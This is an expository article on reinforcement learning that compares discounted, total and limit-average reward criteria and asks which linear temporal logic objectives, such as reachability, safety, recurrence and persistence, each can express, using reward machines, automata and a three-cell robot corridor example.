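# Discounted, total and limit-average reward: which temporal objectives each can express

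## Rewards, criteria and temporal objectives

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act in an environment from rewards, which are numbers it receives after each step. Over an endless run, these rewards form an infinite sequence. To compare two ways of acting, a designer needs a rule, called the optimality criterion, that turns the sequence into a single score. Three criteria are common. Discounted reward is a sum in which later rewards weigh less and less, total reward is a plain sum, and limit-average reward is the average reward per step over the long run.

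People can often describe what they want from an agent more easily in terms of time: reach the goal, never leave the safe zone, keep coming back to the charger. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such temporal objectives, and computer scientists first used it to specify the behaviour of systems they wanted to verify. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a logical specification is more natural to write than a reward for every transition, and that engineers can check a finished policy against it. But standard learning algorithms maximise reward, so someone has to translate the specification into rewards. Roughly, a reward expresses an objective when the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the best behaviour for the objective. Whether such a reward exists depends on the criterion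 (discounted, total or limit-average reward), which bears on the reward hypothesis, the idea that a designer can write every goal as a reward to maximise.

### A robot in a corridor

The usual model of an environment is the finite Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

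A robot moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a charger in cell 3. It starts in cell 1 and has two actions, left and right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. Pushing against an end wall also leaves it in place. Cell 3 has the label b. The other two cells have no label, which we write as a dash.

A run is an infinite alternating sequence of states and actions. One example is 1, right, 2, right, 3, right, 3, …, which has the label sequence – – b b b …. A policy maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, as with "always go right". The policy "go to the charger once, then return to cell 1 and stay there" is not memoryless, because in cell 2 the correct action depends on whether the robot has already been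 to the charger.

An MDP and a policy together fix the probability of every finite beginning of a run, which is the product of the probabilities of the choices and transitions along it. Under "always go right", the run begins 1, 2, 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These probabilities extend in exactly one way to a probability distribution over infinite runs, so the probability that the robot ever reaches the charger is well defined. Under this policy it is 1, since the chance of n slips in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know P and can only act and observe which state it reaches.

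### Three scores for one stream

A reward function assigns a number to each transition, so a run produces a stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … of rewards. The criteria score this stream as follows.

- Discounted reward: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ, with a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Total reward: r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … = Σ rₜ.
- Limit-average reward: the lower limit, as n grows, of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n.

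Since runs are random, the value of a policy is an expectation of these quantities. Three simple streams show how differently the criteria behave.

| Stream | Discounted | at γ = 0.9 | at γ = 0.99 | Total | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then zeros for ever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 at steps 0, 10, 20, … | 1/(1 − γ¹⁰) | 1.54 | 10.46 | ∞ | 0.1 |
| 1 at every step | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 | 100 | ∞ | 1 |

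The discounted entries are geometric series, with ratio γ¹⁰ in the middle row and γ in the last. In the middle stream, the number of ones among the first n rewards is n/10, rounded up. Dividing by n gives an average that tends to 1/10 as n grows.

Only the discounted sum depends on when the reward arrives. If the single 1 arrives at step k instead of step 0, its discounted value falls to γᵏ, which at γ = 0.9 is about a tenth by step 22, while the total stays at 1 and the average at 0. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that a discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum in a process that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. A reward at step k is then received with probability γᵏ, the chance that the process lasts that long.

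If rewards are at most R in absolute value, the discounted sum can never exceed R/(1 − γ). The total has no such bound, and it is infinite for both of the repeating streams above, so it cannot rank one over the other. It can also fail to exist. On the stream 1, −1, 1, −1, … the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and has no limit. A common remedy is to sum the positive and negative rewards separately and take the difference when at least one of the two expected sums is finite. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) uses this definition. It excludes the stream 2, −1, 2, −1, …, an example from *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012), even though the running totals 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, … grow to infinity. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, avoid the problem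 by allowing only nonnegative rewards under the total criterion. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) adds an explicit assumption for the same purpose, which the discounted and average settings do not need when rewards are bounded.

The average of bounded rewards is always finite, but it need not converge. Consider a reward stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The running average is 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s, but tends to 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of 1s. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses this stream as a counterexample. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, obtain such a stream in an MDP with a single state, using a policy that switches between two actions at ever longer intervals.

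The definition therefore uses the lower limit, written lim inf, which is the largest number that the running average eventually stays above, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. In the doubling example it is 1/3. This is a pessimistic convention, but it doesn't change the optimal value. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that a finite MDP with bounded rewards always has an optimal memoryless policy whose average converges, so the lower limit, the upper limit and the ordinary limit give the same best value. Definitions also differ slightly in the order of operations. Kazemi and colleagues take the expectation first and then the lower limit, whereas Latha and colleagues score each run separately. Both orders give the same value for memoryless policies.

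### Eventually, always, until

LTL formulas describe infinite label sequences. They start from basic propositions such as b, combine them with "not" (¬), "and" and "or", and add operators for time:

- ◇b, "eventually b": b holds now or at some later step.
- □b, "always b": b holds now and at every later step.
- a U b, "a until b": b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before it.
- ○b, "next b": b holds at the following step.

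"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined using "until". "Eventually b" is "true until b", and "always b" is "not eventually not b". "Until" also directly expresses a familiar robot task, since (¬c) U b means that the robot must reach b and avoid c on the way. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three classic control exercises into LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is "always up", driving a weak car out of a valley is "eventually goal", and swinging up a pendulum is "eventually always up".

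The pendulum formula nests one operator inside another, and swapping them changes its meaning. The basic objectives follow four patterns. In the table, dots mean that the sequence continues in the same way forever.

| Objective | Formula | Meaning | Satisfies it | Violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | ◇b | b holds at some time | – – b – – – … | – – – – – – … |
| Safety | □b | b holds at every time | b b b b b b … | b b – b b b … |
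| Recurrence (Büchi) | □◇b | b holds infinitely often | – b – b – b … | b b b – – – … |
| Persistence (co-Büchi) | ◇□b | from some time on, b always holds | – – b b b b … | – b – b – b … |

Recurrence requires that, at every moment, there is still a b to come. A robot that keeps returning to its charger satisfies it, as does the lift in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), which keeps returning to the ground floor. Persistence is stricter, since the robot may wander at first but must eventually stay at the charger forever. The alternating sequence – b – b – b … satisfies recurrence but violates persistence.

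Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, derive all four from finite sequences. Given a set of good finite sequences, safety requires every prefix of an infinite sequence to be good, reachability (which they call "guarantee") requires at least one, recurrence infinitely many, and persistence all but finitely many. If "good" means "ends in b", recurrence is □◇b and persistence is ◇□b.

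The four objectives differ in what a finite observation can establish. Once the robot has reached the charger, ◇b is true whatever happens next, and once it has spent a single step off the charger, □b is permanently false. No finite observation can determine whether recurrence (□◇b) or persistence (◇□b) holds, because changing any finite number of labels at the start of a sequence does not affect whether it satisfies either objective.

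Recurrence and persistence are also each other's negations, once b and "not b" change places. Suppose b does not hold infinitely often. Then it holds only finitely many times, so there is a last time (or none at all), and from then on "not b" always holds. In symbols, pushing the negation inwards swaps each operator for its partner:

¬□◇b = ◇¬◇b = ◇□¬b.

The same steps turn ¬◇□b into □◇¬b. In the table, the violating sequence b b b – – – … illustrates the duality between recurrence and persistence, since it fails recurrence of b and satisfies persistence of "not b". Reachability and safety are dual in the same way, since ¬◇b is □¬b. Because ◇□¬b is the negation of □◇b, their probabilities add up to 1 under any policy. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under it satisfies the objective, and an agent with a temporal objective has to maximise this probability.

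### Automata and reward machines

A formula describes whole infinite sequences, but an agent sees labels one at a time. A finite automaton connects the two by reading one label per step and moving among a finite set of states according to fixed rules.

A Büchi automaton marks some of its states as accepting, and it accepts an infinite sequence if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states, *on* and *off*, are enough for "infinitely often b". The automaton moves to *on* whenever it reads b and to *off* whenever it reads a dash, and *on* is the accepting state.

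A Rabin automaton has a finer acceptance condition, given by a list of pairs (A, R) of sets of states. It accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in A infinitely often and every state in R only finitely often. With the same two states and moves, and the single pair A = {*on*}, R = {*off*}, the automaton now accepts exactly the sequences whose run eventually stays in *on*, which is persistence, ◇□b. If R is empty, the pair is equivalent to the Büchi condition.

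A Büchi automaton can also handle persistence if it may choose between moves. It waits in a first state on any label, jumps at some b to a second, accepting state, and stays there as long as it reads b. If it reads a dash there, it has no move left and rejects. The automaton accepts a sequence if some choice of when to jump lets it stay in the accepting state forever. In a random environment this is a problem, because the best time to jump may depend on events that have not happened yet. Kazemi and colleagues therefore use only Büchi automata for which choosing step by step does not lower the satisfaction probability in any MDP. Deterministic Rabin automata avoid this problem because they never have a choice of moves. The sets of sequences that these automata can recognise are the ω-regular objectives, which include everything that LTL can express.

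*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. In the corridor, the equivalent task is for the robot to be on the charger at exactly one step. The automaton has three states, *none*, *one* and *more*. Each b moves it to the next state until it reaches *more*, where it stays. The Rabin pair is A = {*one*} with R empty.

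A reward machine has the same structure but outputs rewards instead of accepting. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with the example of an office robot that delivers coffee. In the machine's first state, nothing earns a reward. Fetching the coffee moves the machine to its second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Formally, a reward machine has a finite set of states U, an initial state, a rule that computes the next machine state from what just happened, and a rule that sets the reward. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state.

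The three-state counter becomes a reward machine if it gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the count at *one*. The step from cell 2 to cell 1 then has a reward of 1 if the robot has spent exactly one step on the charger and 0 if it has never been there. No function of the corridor's own transitions can distinguish these cases. But a reward machine's memory is finite, and Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that no reward machine can express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of visits to a state.

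The information the machine receives will also matter. In general, it may react to the environment's states and actions. A label-only reward machine, which Alur and colleagues call an abstract reward machine, reacts only to labels, so the same machine can be used in environments with entirely different states. In the corridor, it could not distinguish cell 1 from cell 2, because neither has a label.

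To plan with an automaton or a reward machine, one runs it alongside the environment. Each state of the product MDP pairs an environment state with an automaton state. An action updates the environment state according to P, and the label of the cell the robot enters updates the automaton state. The corridor and the counter give nine pairs, of which the robot can reach eight. It cannot reach (3, *none*) because arriving at the charger already raises the count.

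Kazemi and colleagues explain that a memoryless policy on the product corresponds to a policy with finite memory in the original environment. In the corridor, every memoryless policy satisfies "exactly one step on the charger" with probability 0: either it never reaches cell 3, or it stays there, or it leaves and almost surely comes back. In the product, a memoryless policy can go right in (2, *none*) and left in (2, *one*). This policy succeeds with probability 0.9, failing only if the wheels slip on the charger, and no policy does better.

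### Where a run settles

Recurrence and persistence depend only on what a run does in the limit, which in a finite MDP can be described using end components. An end component is a set of states, with a non-empty selection of actions for each, such that no selected action can lead outside the set and the selected actions can lead from every state in the set to every other. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes it as a set of states "in which the system can remain forever".

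Five sets of cells in the corridor qualify: {1} with the action left, {3} with the action right, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and the whole corridor. Cell 2 alone does not qualify, because both of its actions may move the robot to another cell.

Under any policy, a run almost surely (with probability 1) ends up in an end component. This component consists of the states that the run visits infinitely often and, for each state, the actions that the agent takes there infinitely often. There is at least one such state, and at least one such action in each, because there are finitely many states and actions. If one of these actions leads to a state s′ with probability p greater than 0, the chance of missing s′ n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Since the agent takes the action infinitely often, the run almost surely visits s′ infinitely often, so s′ is also in the component, as the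 first condition requires. The second condition holds because the run eventually visits only these states and uses only these actions. It keeps returning to every one of the states, so the actions provide a path between any two of them.

Conversely, every end component has a policy that, from any of its states, stays inside it and visits every one of its states infinitely often. Choosing at random among the selected actions is one such policy. *Revelations* (2024) presents the two directions together as the fundamental theorem of end components and credits it to de Alfaro's 1997 work. Different runs of the same policy can settle in different end components. For example, a robot that drives to cell 2, flips a fair coin there and then heads in one direction for good will settle in {1} half the time and in {3} the other half.

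This reduces questions about infinite behaviour to questions about finite sets. A run satisfies recurrence, □◇b, if the component it settles in contains a b-state, and persistence, ◇□b, if that component contains only b-states. The components {3}, {2, 3} and the whole corridor all satisfy recurrence, but only {3} satisfies persistence. The same method works for other ω-regular objectives in the product, where an end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from A and none from R. The maximum probability of satisfying the objective is then the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component.

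For example, the counter's product with the corridor has nine sets of pairs that form end components: two with the count at *none*, two at *one* and five at *more*. Only the two at *one* are accepting, namely cell 1 alone and cells 1 and 2 together. The robot enters one of these with probability at most 0.9, because both require a clean departure from the charger. In the corridor the robot can get from any cell to any other, but in the product it cannot go back from *more* to *one*, so a mistake there is permanent. Kazemi and colleagues warn about this feature.

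## What it means for a reward to express an objective

Researchers use different tests for whether a reward expresses an objective, and a reward can pass one and fail another. The tests differ mainly in what the designer knows when writing the reward. In the table, a reward "works" in an MDP if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective.

| Standard | The designer knows | Requirement |
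|---|---|---|
| Known environment | states, actions, labels and the transition function P | the reward works in this one MDP |
| Unknown probabilities | states, actions and labels | the reward works for every P |
| Label-only | the objective | one label-only reward machine works in every MDP |
| Exact value | any of the above | every policy's expected reward equals its satisfaction probability |

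Each of the first three standards is stricter than the one above it. A designer can ask for exact values at any of them, and a reward with exact values always works.

### Only the best policies have to match

For an MDP M and an objective φ, let Opt(M, φ) be the set of policies with the highest probability of satisfying φ, and let Opt(M, R) be the set of policies that earn the most under a reward R. The reward works if every policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for φ, that is, if Opt(M, R) ⊆ Opt(M, φ). The reward may still favour some policies in Opt(M, φ) over others. In the corridor, a robot that waits in cell 1 for a thousand steps and then drives to the charger satisfies "eventually b" with probability 1, as does a robot that drives there at once. A discounted reward for each step on the charger works, even though it makes only the quick robot optimal. A reward of 0 everywhere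 does not work, because it makes every policy optimal, including "always go left".

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter test: given a set of acceptable policies, is there an ordinary reward function, one without memory, under which exactly those policies are optimal? In one of the paper's examples, the same two actions are available in each of two states, and the agent has to use each action in exactly one state. Two deterministic memoryless policies do this. If a discounted reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that use the same action everywhere are optimal too. No ordinary reward function can therefore make only the acceptable pair optimal. An ordinary reward function can still make one of the pair the only optimal policy, which is enough to meet the one-way condition.

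Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

### If the designer knows P

Even in a known environment, a reward may fail because it lacks memory. Under the discounted and limit-average criteria, an ordinary reward function always has a memoryless optimal policy. But in the corridor, every memoryless policy satisfies "exactly one step on the charger" with probability 0, while a policy with memory achieves 0.9. So for any such reward function, some reward-optimal policy fails at the task. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves the limit-average case with a petrol-station example, in which a car that visits the station once and then idles forever has the same long-run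 average reward as a car that idles from the start.

This obstacle does not arise for any ω-regular objective if the reward can depend on the state of an automaton. The proof starts from an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state of the product MDP.

To find such a policy, consider an accepting end component of the product and a state v in it that belongs to the set A of the Rabin pair that makes the component accepting. In v, the agent takes any one of the component's actions. In every other state of the component, it takes one that may bring it one step closer to v. The agent then returns to v infinitely often, and the states it keeps visiting form an accepting end component with a single action per state. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* calls this an accepting simple end component.

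Simple components can overlap, so we order them in a list. In a state that belongs to one or more of them, the agent takes the action of the component that comes first. It can later switch only to a component earlier in the list, so it eventually stays in one. In states outside every simple component, the agent maximises the probability of reaching one, which requires only one fixed action per state. These choices define a policy σ. No policy satisfies the objective with higher probability, because a run that satisfies it almost surely visits every state of some accepting end component, and so reaches a simple one.

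A reward machine can track the automaton's state and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes σ's action, and 0 otherwise. Under discounting, σ then achieves the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). Another policy achieves this value only if it departs from σ with probability 0. Every reward-optimal policy therefore behaves like σ and is optimal for the objective.

Limit-average reward needs an extra machine state, because a single departure from σ does not change a long-run average. In the corridor, σ leaves the charger immediately after arriving. A robot that deliberately stays for a second step has failed permanently, but its average is still 1 if it follows σ from then on. The machine therefore enters the extra state at the first departure from σ, never leaves it, and gives reward 0 from then on. The expected average is then the probability of never departing from σ, so only policies that behave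 like σ can reach 1.

Under total reward, a reward of 1 per step would add up to infinity. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the original machine prevents this. Each step that follows σ then gets a reward of 0 and each departure gets −1, so a policy attains the maximum total of 0 only if it almost surely never departs from σ.

With memory and a known P, all three criteria can express every ω-regular objective, so this standard does not distinguish them. It is also of little practical use, because the designer has to compute σ before writing the reward, and the agent can learn from the reward only a solution that the designer already has. The method of Abel and colleagues for designing ordinary reward functions also takes P as an input. It finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists.

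### If the reward has to come first

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has to choose the reward before knowing P. The proof above established that for each P there is a reward that works, but the designer needs the stronger result that a single reward works for every P.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an agent that should reach a goal without entering a bad state. The agent has two actions at the start. Action a₁ leads through a bad state, b₁, to the goal, so it always fails. Action a₂ leads through a safe state to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters another bad state, b₂, and stays there forever. For every p below 1, a₂ is the better choice.

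Suppose that the designer pays 1 for reaching the goal, charges a penalty r for every step that ends in a bad state, and uses a discount factor of 0.8. The two actions are then worth

- a₁: 0.8 − r,
- a₂: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr,

where the 5 is the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, for the repeated penalties in b₂. The agent prefers a₂ if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 will do. At p = 0.19 it has to exceed 3.04, and as p approaches 0.2 the required penalty grows without limit. Every p between 0 and 0.2 therefore has a penalty that works, but no single penalty works for all of them. At p = 0.3 no penalty works at all. The designer would have to pay the agent more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state, which Littman and colleagues describe as rewarding it for bumping into things.

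This failure depends on using the same penalty in both bad states. If the designer sets the penalty to 0.8 in b₁ and 0 in b₂, then a₁ has value 0 and a₂ has value 0.8(1 − p), so a₂ is better for every p below 1. But a finer reward does not always help. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks and some sets of environments with the same states and actions, each environment has a suitable ordinary reward function but no single function suits them all.

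Alur and colleagues turn the stronger claim into a definition. An optimality-preserving translation is a computable function that takes the states S, the actions A, the initial state s₀, the labels L and the objective φ, and returns a reward specification R such that

Opt(M, R) ⊆ Opt(M, φ) for every transition function P, where M = (S, A, s₀, P, L).

The specification can be an ordinary reward function or a reward machine. For discounted reward, the specification includes the discount factor γ, so the designer must also choose γ without knowing P.

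This is the standard that matters when P is unknown. Such a translation lets the designer use an ordinary learning algorithm, which deals with the unknown probabilities. If the reward depended on P, the designer would have to estimate P first, and a wrong estimate could make the wrong policy optimal. The criteria also differ under this definition, since Alur and colleagues prove that discounted reward cannot express even reachability, however much memory the reward has.

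Some published guarantees fall between the case where the designer knows P and the case where the designer does not. In one type, the designer fixes the construction in advance but sets a parameter, such as γ, after learning P. Alur and colleagues review two such results, in which the reward works once the parameter exceeds a threshold that depends on P. Kazemi and colleagues instead restrict the environments and the objectives. Their basic setting is the communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other. They consider only absolute liveness objectives. A sequence that satisfies such an objective still satisfies it after any finite sequence is added at the front. Recurrence and persistence have this property, but safety does not, because adding one bad step at the front violates it.

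### One machine for every environment

An optimality-preserving translation may still produce a different reward for each set of states and actions, so the reward may be less portable than an LTL formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective environment-specific if it is defined using a particular environment's states and actions, and environment-generic if it is defined using only features, which a labelling function assigns to states and actions. "Reach the goal" is generic, since it applies to a grid of any size. The label-only standard requires the reward to be equally portable. Littman and colleagues motivate this by comparing a reward to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy, and they want the same program to work on every input.

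In their example, a penalty of 0.8 in b₁ and none in b₂ does not meet this standard, because both states have the label "bad". A label-only machine can instead use one bit of memory to give a reward of 1 at the goal only if no bad state has occurred. Action a₁ then has value 0 and a₂ has value 0.8(1 − p), as before.

The distinction between the two standards also explains how two results about limit-average reward can both be true. Alur and colleagues proved that no label-only machine expresses recurrence, □◇b, in every MDP. They left open whether a translation could succeed by building a different machine for each set of states, actions and labels. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* later proved that such a translation exists for every ω-regular objective. Its machines read states and actions as well as labels, so the earlier theorem does not apply to them.

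### Equal values and equal rankings

Some rewards match an objective for every policy, not just the best ones. For reachability under limit-average reward, Alur and colleagues use a label-only machine that gives a reward of 0 until b first occurs and 1 at every step from then on. A run that reaches b has an average of 1, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of reaching b, for every policy in every MDP. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 until b first fails and 0 afterwards.

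Optimality requires less than this. The general machines in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* have two weaker properties. No policy's reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and for every policy ρ there is a policy ρ′ whose reward is at least the satisfaction probability of ρ. If π is reward-optimal, then for any ρ

satisfaction(ρ) ≤ reward(ρ′) ≤ reward(π) ≤ satisfaction(π),

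so π is optimal for the objective. Below the top, the reward may rank policies quite differently from the objective. The limit-average machine built from σ shows how far apart the rankings can be. A robot that deliberately waits one step in cell 1 and then follows σ still succeeds with probability 0.9, but its average reward is 0, the same as for a robot that never leaves cell 1.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) requires the whole ranking of policies to match. It defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a distribution over initial states. An objective specification ranks all memoryless policies in that environment, with ties allowed. One formalism, such as discounted reward or LTL, can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking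 that the other can. The paper compares rankings mainly because training often stops short of an optimal policy, and a reward that also ranks imperfect policies correctly is then more likely to give a useful signal.

This standard is stricter than an optimality-preserving translation because the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies, while a translation only needs to get the best policies right. Failing to reproduce a ranking therefore does not rule out a translation. The standard is also more lenient, because the designer knows P when choosing the reward. A reward that reproduces a ranking for one P may fail for another.

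The corridor gives an example of such a failure. Suppose that in every cell the robot goes right with probability x and left otherwise, and that the objective is to reach the charger. If x is greater than 0, the robot succeeds with probability 1, and if x is 0, it never leaves cell 1. The correct ranking puts all policies with x > 0 at the same level and x = 0 below them. No discounted reward can reproduce this ranking, even with a reward machine, because the discounted value varies continuously with x. The probability of any finite beginning of a run is continuous in x, and if rewards are at most R in absolute value, everything after step n contributes at most γⁿR/(1 − γ). A value that is the same for every x > 0 must therefore be the same at x = 0 too. Subramani and colleagues use this continuity in their comparison of discounted reward with LTL. However, a discounted reward of 1 for each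 step on the charger still makes "always go right" optimal, and that policy reaches the charger with probability 1.

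## Why discounted reward cannot capture recurrence and persistence

Under discounting, what happens after step t can change the score only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as t grows. But recurrence (□◇b) and persistence (◇□b) depend entirely on what happens after step t, however large t is. This conflict already appears in the scores of single runs, and it gets worse when an agent maximises an expected score.

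### How much the future can still change

Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loses no generality for bounded rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward shifts all scores equally, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant scales all scores by that constant, so neither operation changes which policies are optimal.

Suppose that two runs agree for their first t steps. A reward machine then reads the same input in both and pays the same rewards r₀, …, rₜ₋₁. From step t on, each run earns at least 0 and at most γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … , so the two scores differ by at most

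γᵗ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted score is 100. Two runs that agree for the first 100 steps can still differ in score by up to 36.6. If they agree for the first 459 steps, their scores differ by less than 1, and if they agree for the first 1,000, by less than 0.005.

This property is uniform continuity, which means that for any margin, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the run can change the score by at most that margin. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a general definition of discounting, without a factor γ. Yang and colleagues prove that it also makes such objectives learnable from samples.

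Suppose a designer wants every run that satisfies the objective to score 1 and every run that violates it to score 0. Choose t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is below 1. Two runs that agree for t steps then have scores less than 1 apart, so they must have the same score. The first t steps therefore determine whether a run satisfies the objective. At γ = 0.99, 459 steps are enough. Larger rewards only increase this number, to 1,146 for rewards of up to 1,000.

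None of the four basic objectives (reachability, safety, recurrence and persistence) can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. A robot that has not reached its charger by step 459 may reach it at step 460, and a robot that has stayed on the charger through step 459 may then leave. A discounted score therefore cannot equal the verdict for any of these objectives.

### Thresholds on the score

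A designer could make the weaker demand that the satisfying runs are those whose score passes some threshold c. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) studies agents that only have to keep a discounted cost on the required side of a threshold, instead of optimising it.

Safety and reachability both pass this weaker test. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each step at which b holds gives a reward of 1. If b always holds, the score is 100, and a failure at step k lowers it by at least 0.99ᵏ. So □b holds exactly when the score is at least 100, and ◇b holds exactly when the score is more than 0.

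The tail bound shows that thresholds cannot express much more than this. Suppose a run scores δ less than c, and choose t so that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is smaller than δ. Every run with the same first t steps then also scores less than c, so those steps are enough to establish failure. "Score at least c" is therefore a safety objective in Manna and Pnueli's broad sense. If a run instead scores more than c, then for large enough t every run with the same first t steps does too, so "score more than c" is a reachability objective in the same broad sense. Bansal and colleagues use this classification to turn threshold problems into safety and reachability games. Their algorithm needs 1/γ to be a whole number, but *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves the classification for every discount factor.

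No finite beginning of a run determines whether the run satisfies recurrence or persistence. Any such beginning can continue with b at every step, which satisfies both objectives, or with b never occurring again, which violates both.

Suppose that recurrence held exactly for the runs that score at least c. The run in which b never occurs violates recurrence, so it scores less than c, and so does every continuation of some finite beginning of it. But one of those continuations has b at every later step, so it satisfies recurrence and would have to score at least c, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that recurrence held exactly for the runs that score more than c. The run in which b always holds would score more than c, and so would every continuation of some finite beginning of it. But b never occurs again in one of those continuations, so it violates recurrence, which is again a contradiction.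 The same runs rule out both kinds of threshold for persistence. Upper thresholds such as "at most c" fail too, since changing the sign of every reward turns them into lower ones.

Discounted reward can fail to capture recurrence even when the score loses no information about the label sequence. With γ = 1/3 and a reward of 1 per visit to b, the score determines the whole sequence. If two sequences first differ at step k, the visit at step k adds 3⁻ᵏ, while all later steps together add at most half as much, so the scores differ. In principle, one could work out from the score whether b occurs infinitely often. But the score ranks some runs in the wrong order. A single visit at step 0 scores 1, while visits at every step from step 1 on score 1/2, so an agent that maximises the score will choose the single visit.

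Conversely, some thresholds on discounted reward correspond to no temporal objective in the usual sense, because no finite automaton can recognise the runs that reach them. *Comparator automata in quantitative verification* (2018) proves that such a rational threshold exists for every γ whose inverse is a fraction and not a whole number, such as γ = 0.99, whose inverse is 100/99. The proof uses only a reward of 1 for one label and 0 for the other.

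### Paying for every visit

The obvious reward for recurrence is a fixed payment for each visit to b. For a general ω-regular objective, the designer would pay for each visit to an accepting state of a Büchi automaton. At γ = 0.99, consider two runs:

- b holds at each of the first 100 steps and then never again. The score is (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 63.4.
- b holds at every 100th step forever, that is, at steps 99, 199, 299 and so on. The score is 0.99⁹⁹/(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 0.58.

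The first run violates recurrence but scores over a hundred times as much as the second, which satisfies it. A γ above about 0.9999 orders these two runs correctly, but it still gets other pairs wrong. If we replace 100 with n and let n grow, the violating run's score approaches the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), and the satisfying run's score approaches 0. For every discount factor, the violating run therefore scores higher when n is large enough.

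The corresponding reward for persistence is a penalty of 1 for each step at which b fails. A robot that spends 100 steps away from its charger and then stays there forever satisfies persistence and scores −63.4. A robot that leaves the charger for one step in every 100, forever, violates persistence and scores −0.58.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, rewarding each visit also makes an agent accept too much risk. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is sure to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 chance of producing one at every step and a 0.5 chance of producing none. The first satisfies the objective with probability 1, the second with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per accepting transition, the first policy's expected discounted reward is about 10.5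 if its rewards come at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on, while the second's is 0.5 × 100 = 50.

A higher discount factor does not help here, because it brings the comparison closer to one between long-run averages, 0.1 against 0.5. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) contains a similar example that is easy to solve for γ. Action A leads to an accepting state that the agent then revisits every second step. Action B leads, with probability α, to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a sink, a state it can never leave. Counting from the first visit, the actions are worth

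- A: 1/(1 − γ²),
- B: α/(1 − γ).

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), A is worth more only if γ < 1/α − 1. For α = 0.9, γ must be below 0.12. *DeepLTL* (2024) adapts the example so that the risk of ending in the sink is only 0.01. With the same two loops, γ would have to be below 0.0102. For every γ above 0, there is some α less than 1 at which the agent takes the risk.

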